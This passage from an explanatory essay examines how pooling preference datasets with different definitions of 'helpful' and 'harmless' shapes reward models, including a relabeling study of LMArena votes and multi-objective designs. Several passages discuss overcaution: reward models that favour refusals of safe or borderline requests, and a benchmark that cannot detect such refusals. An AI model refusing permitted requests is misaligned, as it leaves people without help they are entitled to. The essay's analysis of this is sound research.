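UltraFeedback has almost three times as many pairs as HH-RLHF, mostly because it has four responses to each prompt and Dong and colleagues used every comparison that wasn't a tie. One prompt can therefore produce six pairs, whereas HH-RLHF has about one pair per prompt. If each prompt counted equally, HH-RLHF would be the largest dataset in the mixture.

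Safety labels make up very little of it. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) trains on a version with eight of the ten datasets and lists the same 115,396 HH-RLHF pairs as the helpful part alone. That leaves PKU-SafeRLHF, with 3% of the pairs, as the only dataset labeled for safety. (Its size exactly matches Le and colleagues' training set, so they almost certainly used the same 30K release.)

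Some newer mixtures are narrower. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes one with 82,000 pairs, about 50,000 of them from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which have similar guidelines. The mixture also includes pairs in which a strong model wrote the bad response, for instance by answering a slightly different question, and a weaker model wrote the good one. The labels for these pairs come from how the developers made them, not from a judge's comparison of the responses.

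### What one score learns from two definitions

Suppose two datasets contain many pairs like the wine stain example, with a list of steps and a clarifying question. Dataset A has 8,000 such pairs, and its judges prefer the list 80% of the time. Dataset B has 2,000, and its judges prefer the question 80% of the time. In the mixture, the list wins

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

of the comparisons. A reward model that cannot tell the datasets apart learns a score gap of log(0.68/0.32) ≈ 0.75 in favour of the list. It agrees with 80% of A's labels and 20% of B's. If B's creators then release another 8,000 pairs, the list wins only 47% of the comparisons and the model starts to favour the question, although no judge has changed their mind.

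A model that can partly tell the datasets apart can fit the labels better. Suppose that 90% of B's prompts are long, compared with 10% of A's. Then 2,600 of the original 10,000 pairs have long prompts, and the list wins 38% of those. It wins 78% of the 7,400 pairs with short prompts. If the model favours the question after long prompts and the list after short ones, its average loss falls from 0.63 to 0.56, and its accuracy on new pairs from the same mixture rises from 68% to 74%.

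Someone who describes the jumper at length would now get a question, and someone who types one line would get a list, only because B's prompts were longer. An ordinary test would still count the change as an improvement.

Real mixtures contain such cues, including prompt length. In Dong and colleagues' mixture, the average prompt has about 22 tokens in PKU-SafeRLHF, 162 in UltraFeedback and 530 in HelpSteer. Bai and colleagues suspected that their models trained on mixed data used such cues to choose a criterion. This can be useful when the cue is relevant, such as a request for something dangerous, but prompt length usually isn't.

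### Relabeling LMArena votes

Movva and colleagues tried to remove one conflict by changing labels. LMArena voters tend to reject refusals, even of toxic requests. The researchers ranked the pairs by how strongly one response refused while the other complied, and reversed the labels of up to 1,000 top-ranked pairs. They then trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B and tested it on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

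The reward model got 8.9% of the safety questions right with the original votes and 46.2% with 1,000 labels reversed. Movva and colleagues report this as a "37%" gain, which is in percentage points. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

Each question has four responses, so guessing would score 25%. The original model did much worse than that. The relabeled model still favoured a wrong response more than half the time, while several reward models tested in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scored above 90%.

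The safety questions also depend on a particular definition of a good response. Each has one response that declines the request and three that comply, and declining is always marked correct. In one published example, a user wants to build a homemade tattoo gun. The response marked correct declines because of the risk of infection and scarring, but an LMArena voter could reasonably think that an adult is entitled to the instructions. Malik and colleagues left out several disputed kinds of request and checked every example by hand, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

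A reward model that always favoured refusals would get every safety question right. The rest of the benchmark mostly compares good answers with bad ones, so it would not detect a model that refuses harmless requests. The claim of "no cost to general performance" therefore does not cover this problem, which is the most likely one to result from reversing votes against refusals. A test on safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest, would help to measure it.

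The experiment is good evidence that a small number of labels can strongly affect how a reward model scores refusals. It doesn't show that the voters made mistakes, and reversing their votes replaces their standard with one closer to the benchmark's.

That choice also affects which AI models look best. Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ratings with the reversed labels, which changed the scores of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

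A better reward model does not guarantee a safer assistant. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce assistants of quite different quality. Malik and colleagues likewise conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for training an assistant well.

### Keeping the definitions apart

A developer can train a separate reward model for each quality and decide later how to combine them. Ji and colleagues did this with PKU-SafeRLHF, and their assistants became both more helpful and more harmless. This approach requires training and running several models. Their scores have no common unit, so someone has to decide how many points of helpfulness are worth one point of safety.

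Splitting the data can also remove information that a model needs. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness models, trained on only one part of HH-RLHF, favoured refusals on safe prompts far more often than the models trained on both parts. Separate models work better when judges have rated each quality on both ordinary and dangerous requests.

**Several scores and a gate.** Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, which gives each response 19 scores learned from eight datasets. A small network called a gate reads the prompt and decides how much each score counts:

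$$R(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, r'_k(x, y), \qquad g_k(x) \geq 0, \quad \sum_k g_k(x) = 1$$

Here $r'_k$ is the $k$-th score after a correction for verbosity, because most of the scores tended to be higher for longer responses. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and a refusal scores 0.2 and 1.0. If the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2, the answer gets a total of 0.74 and the refusal gets 0.36. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the answer gets 0.34 and the refusal gets 0.76.

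The reward model ArmoRM has separate helpfulness scores for HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. About 200 people in the US rated HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback using a different rubric. ArmoRM's developers considered merging the two scores but kept them apart because of these differences, which avoided the jingle fallacy of assuming that two measures with the same name measure the same thing.

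On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for the single-score model it was built from. It did better on difficult chat, safety and reasoning but slightly worse on ordinary chat (96.9 against 99.4). The separate scores may not explain the whole gain, because the gate was also trained on additional data. Another model, trained on Dong and colleagues' mixture to compare two responses directly, scored 85.7 without separate scores.

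Conflicts between the datasets' labels can still affect which score counts most, because the gate learned its weights from ten pooled preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and the Reddit votes. And since its only input is the prompt, the gate can learn the same accidental cues as a single-score model. HH-RLHF couldn't have its own score because the method needs a rating for each response, and the dataset contains only comparisons.

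A reward model can also take a written definition of "helpful" or "harmless" as an input. *RewardAnything* (2025) presents a reward model that follows written principles, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) gives AI judges written guidance on how to evaluate responses. In principle, such a model could score the same pair of responses under both Anthropic's instructions and NVIDIA's, without a compromise between the two.

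How well this works depends on whether the model follows the rubric. In Pan and colleagues' tests, a language model given an explicit rule still judged the individual criteria differently from people, and Zhou and Li found that reward models did not reliably adjust to a style stated in the prompt. A rubric also can't capture habits that annotators never wrote down, and Reddit voters had no rubric.

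**Weights for each annotator.** Movva and colleagues let the preference for prose or lists vary between Community Alignment annotators. They estimated the average preference from people who had labeled relatively little, then adjusted it for each of the others using up to 16 of that person's conversations. This improved AUC on the person's remaining conversations by at most 1.1%, a small gain, but from a single feature. They did not personalize political preferences, to avoid creating echo chambers.

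One difficulty is that a choice doesn't show why someone made it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The choice is equally consistent with wanting small classes and with preferring names early in the alphabet, but people assume the first reason. In two experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, the researchers showed participants the preferences a model had inferred and let them correct the model. The corrections made the model better at predicting later choices.

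The method may help less with AI responses, where the preferences it identified accounted for only 6% of the variation, compared with 14% to 17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. Annotator-specific weights also require identifiers and many labels per person, and they don't determine which weights an assistant should use for someone new.

### Does pooling average out the differences?

The case for pooling datasets is that no single one covers everything people ask, more data usually helps, and combining data from several groups should dilute each group's quirks. The first two reasons are fairly strong. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the Tulu mixture (270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o) and Skywork's curated collection (80,000 pairs), separately and together. The table shows the best result for each starting model.

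| Starting model | Average: Tulu | Average: Skywork | Average: both | Safety: Tulu | Safety: Skywork | Safety: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 81.1 | 88.0 | 89.8 |
| Tulu 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 81.3 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 | 81.8 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 86.7 | 92.0 | 89.6 |

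Pooling gave the best average every time, but on safety, four of the five pooled models scored between the models trained on each collection alone. The two collections may reflect different definitions of safety, or the Tulu data may have diluted Skywork's safety examples. Either way, a developer who cared mainly about safety would usually have done better with Skywork alone.

The effect of pooling datasets depends on why they differ. Suppose five groups of annotators share a standard, but each picks the wrong response on 30% of pairs, independently of the others. The majority is then right on 84% of pairs, so pooling removes almost half of the errors. Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but three groups prefer a response that lists steps and two prefer one that asks a clarifying question. The majority always picks the list. Adding more groups with the same split makes that result more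 certain, but no closer to what the minority wants.

Errors in real mixtures are not fully independent either. GPT-4 supplied 62% of the labels in Dong and colleagues' mixture. If it favors responses that resemble its own, the datasets it labeled will share that bias, and pooling them will reinforce it.

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) combined 45,000 LMArena pairs labeled by users with 110,000 labeled by the language model Gemini 3 Flash. When every label counted equally, the combined data gave better results than the Gemini labels alone, but no better than the user labels alone.

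They then learned a weight for each training pair. Their method trains a reward model, calculates how a small change in each pair's weight would affect the model's loss on a chosen target dataset, and adjusts the weights accordingly. With these weights, combining the human and Gemini labels worked better than using either alone.

The weights can also adapt the data to a different standard. When the researchers trained on about 155,000 LMArena votes and tested on science, mathematics and coding preferences from other sources, the loss was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 a model would get by giving every pair a probability of 50%. Weighting the votes reduced the loss to 0.557. Part of the gain probably came from favouring pairs on relevant subjects and part from favouring votes that matched the target's criteria, but the result doesn't show how much came from each.

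This approach requires several training runs and a trusted target dataset, here 6,796 pairs. The computation is manageable because weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model also helped models of up to 7 billion. But somebody still has to choose the target dataset, which determines which definition of "helpful" the model learns.

Filtering a mixture with an existing reward model involves a similar choice. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) does this and finds many UltraFeedback and HelpSteer pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response higher. It treats these pairs as potentially mislabeled, but a careful judge using a different rubric from the reward model's would produce the same disagreement.

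The ranking of preference datasets depends on the benchmark, because each benchmark is built on its own standard for a good response. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares reward models trained on different public datasets. The one trained on 100,000 LMArena votes scored 69.4 on a test made from LMArena votes and 52.2 on RewardBench 2. One trained on a mixture for the OLMo 2 models scored 63.1 and 66.7 on the same two tests.

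### What datasets would need to publish

Before mixing two datasets, a developer would want to know whether their labels are compatible. The finished labels are not enough to tell.

The full instructions, including worked examples and any changes made during the project, are the easiest thing to publish. With them, a developer can check whether a careful judge would label the same pair differently under the two rubrics. For HelpSteer3-Preference, released in 2025, Wang and colleagues published their guidelines in an appendix. They also asked annotators to explain each choice in a sentence or two, which helps because a choice alone doesn't show why the annotator made it.

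Researchers can use annotator identifiers to find people who consistently apply a different definition. Community Alignment, also from 2025, includes these identifiers, along with annotators' country, age, gender, education and politics, and written explanations for some choices. Movva and colleagues needed the identifiers to estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose to lists.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets that include several judgments of each pair: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. These judgments show how much annotators disagree, but not how often one person would give the same answer twice. Measuring that requires annotators to judge some pairs again after a delay, and none of the releases from 2025 and 2026 seems to include such repeats by design.

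There is also no shared set of anchor pairs for each project's annotators to judge under their own rubric. Comparing their judgments would directly measure how far two datasets' definitions agree. The set should include cases where definitions are likely to differ, such as refusals of borderline requests, clarifying questions, and the same content written as prose and as a list. Random pairs would mostly show that everyone prefers a relevant answer to an irrelevant one.

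If two projects both labeled the same 400 anchor pairs, they could estimate their rate of agreement to within about five percentage points. Repeated judgments would show how much of the disagreement was noise. The 400 pairs would add about 1% to the number of pairs to label for a dataset the size of HelpSteer3-Preference.
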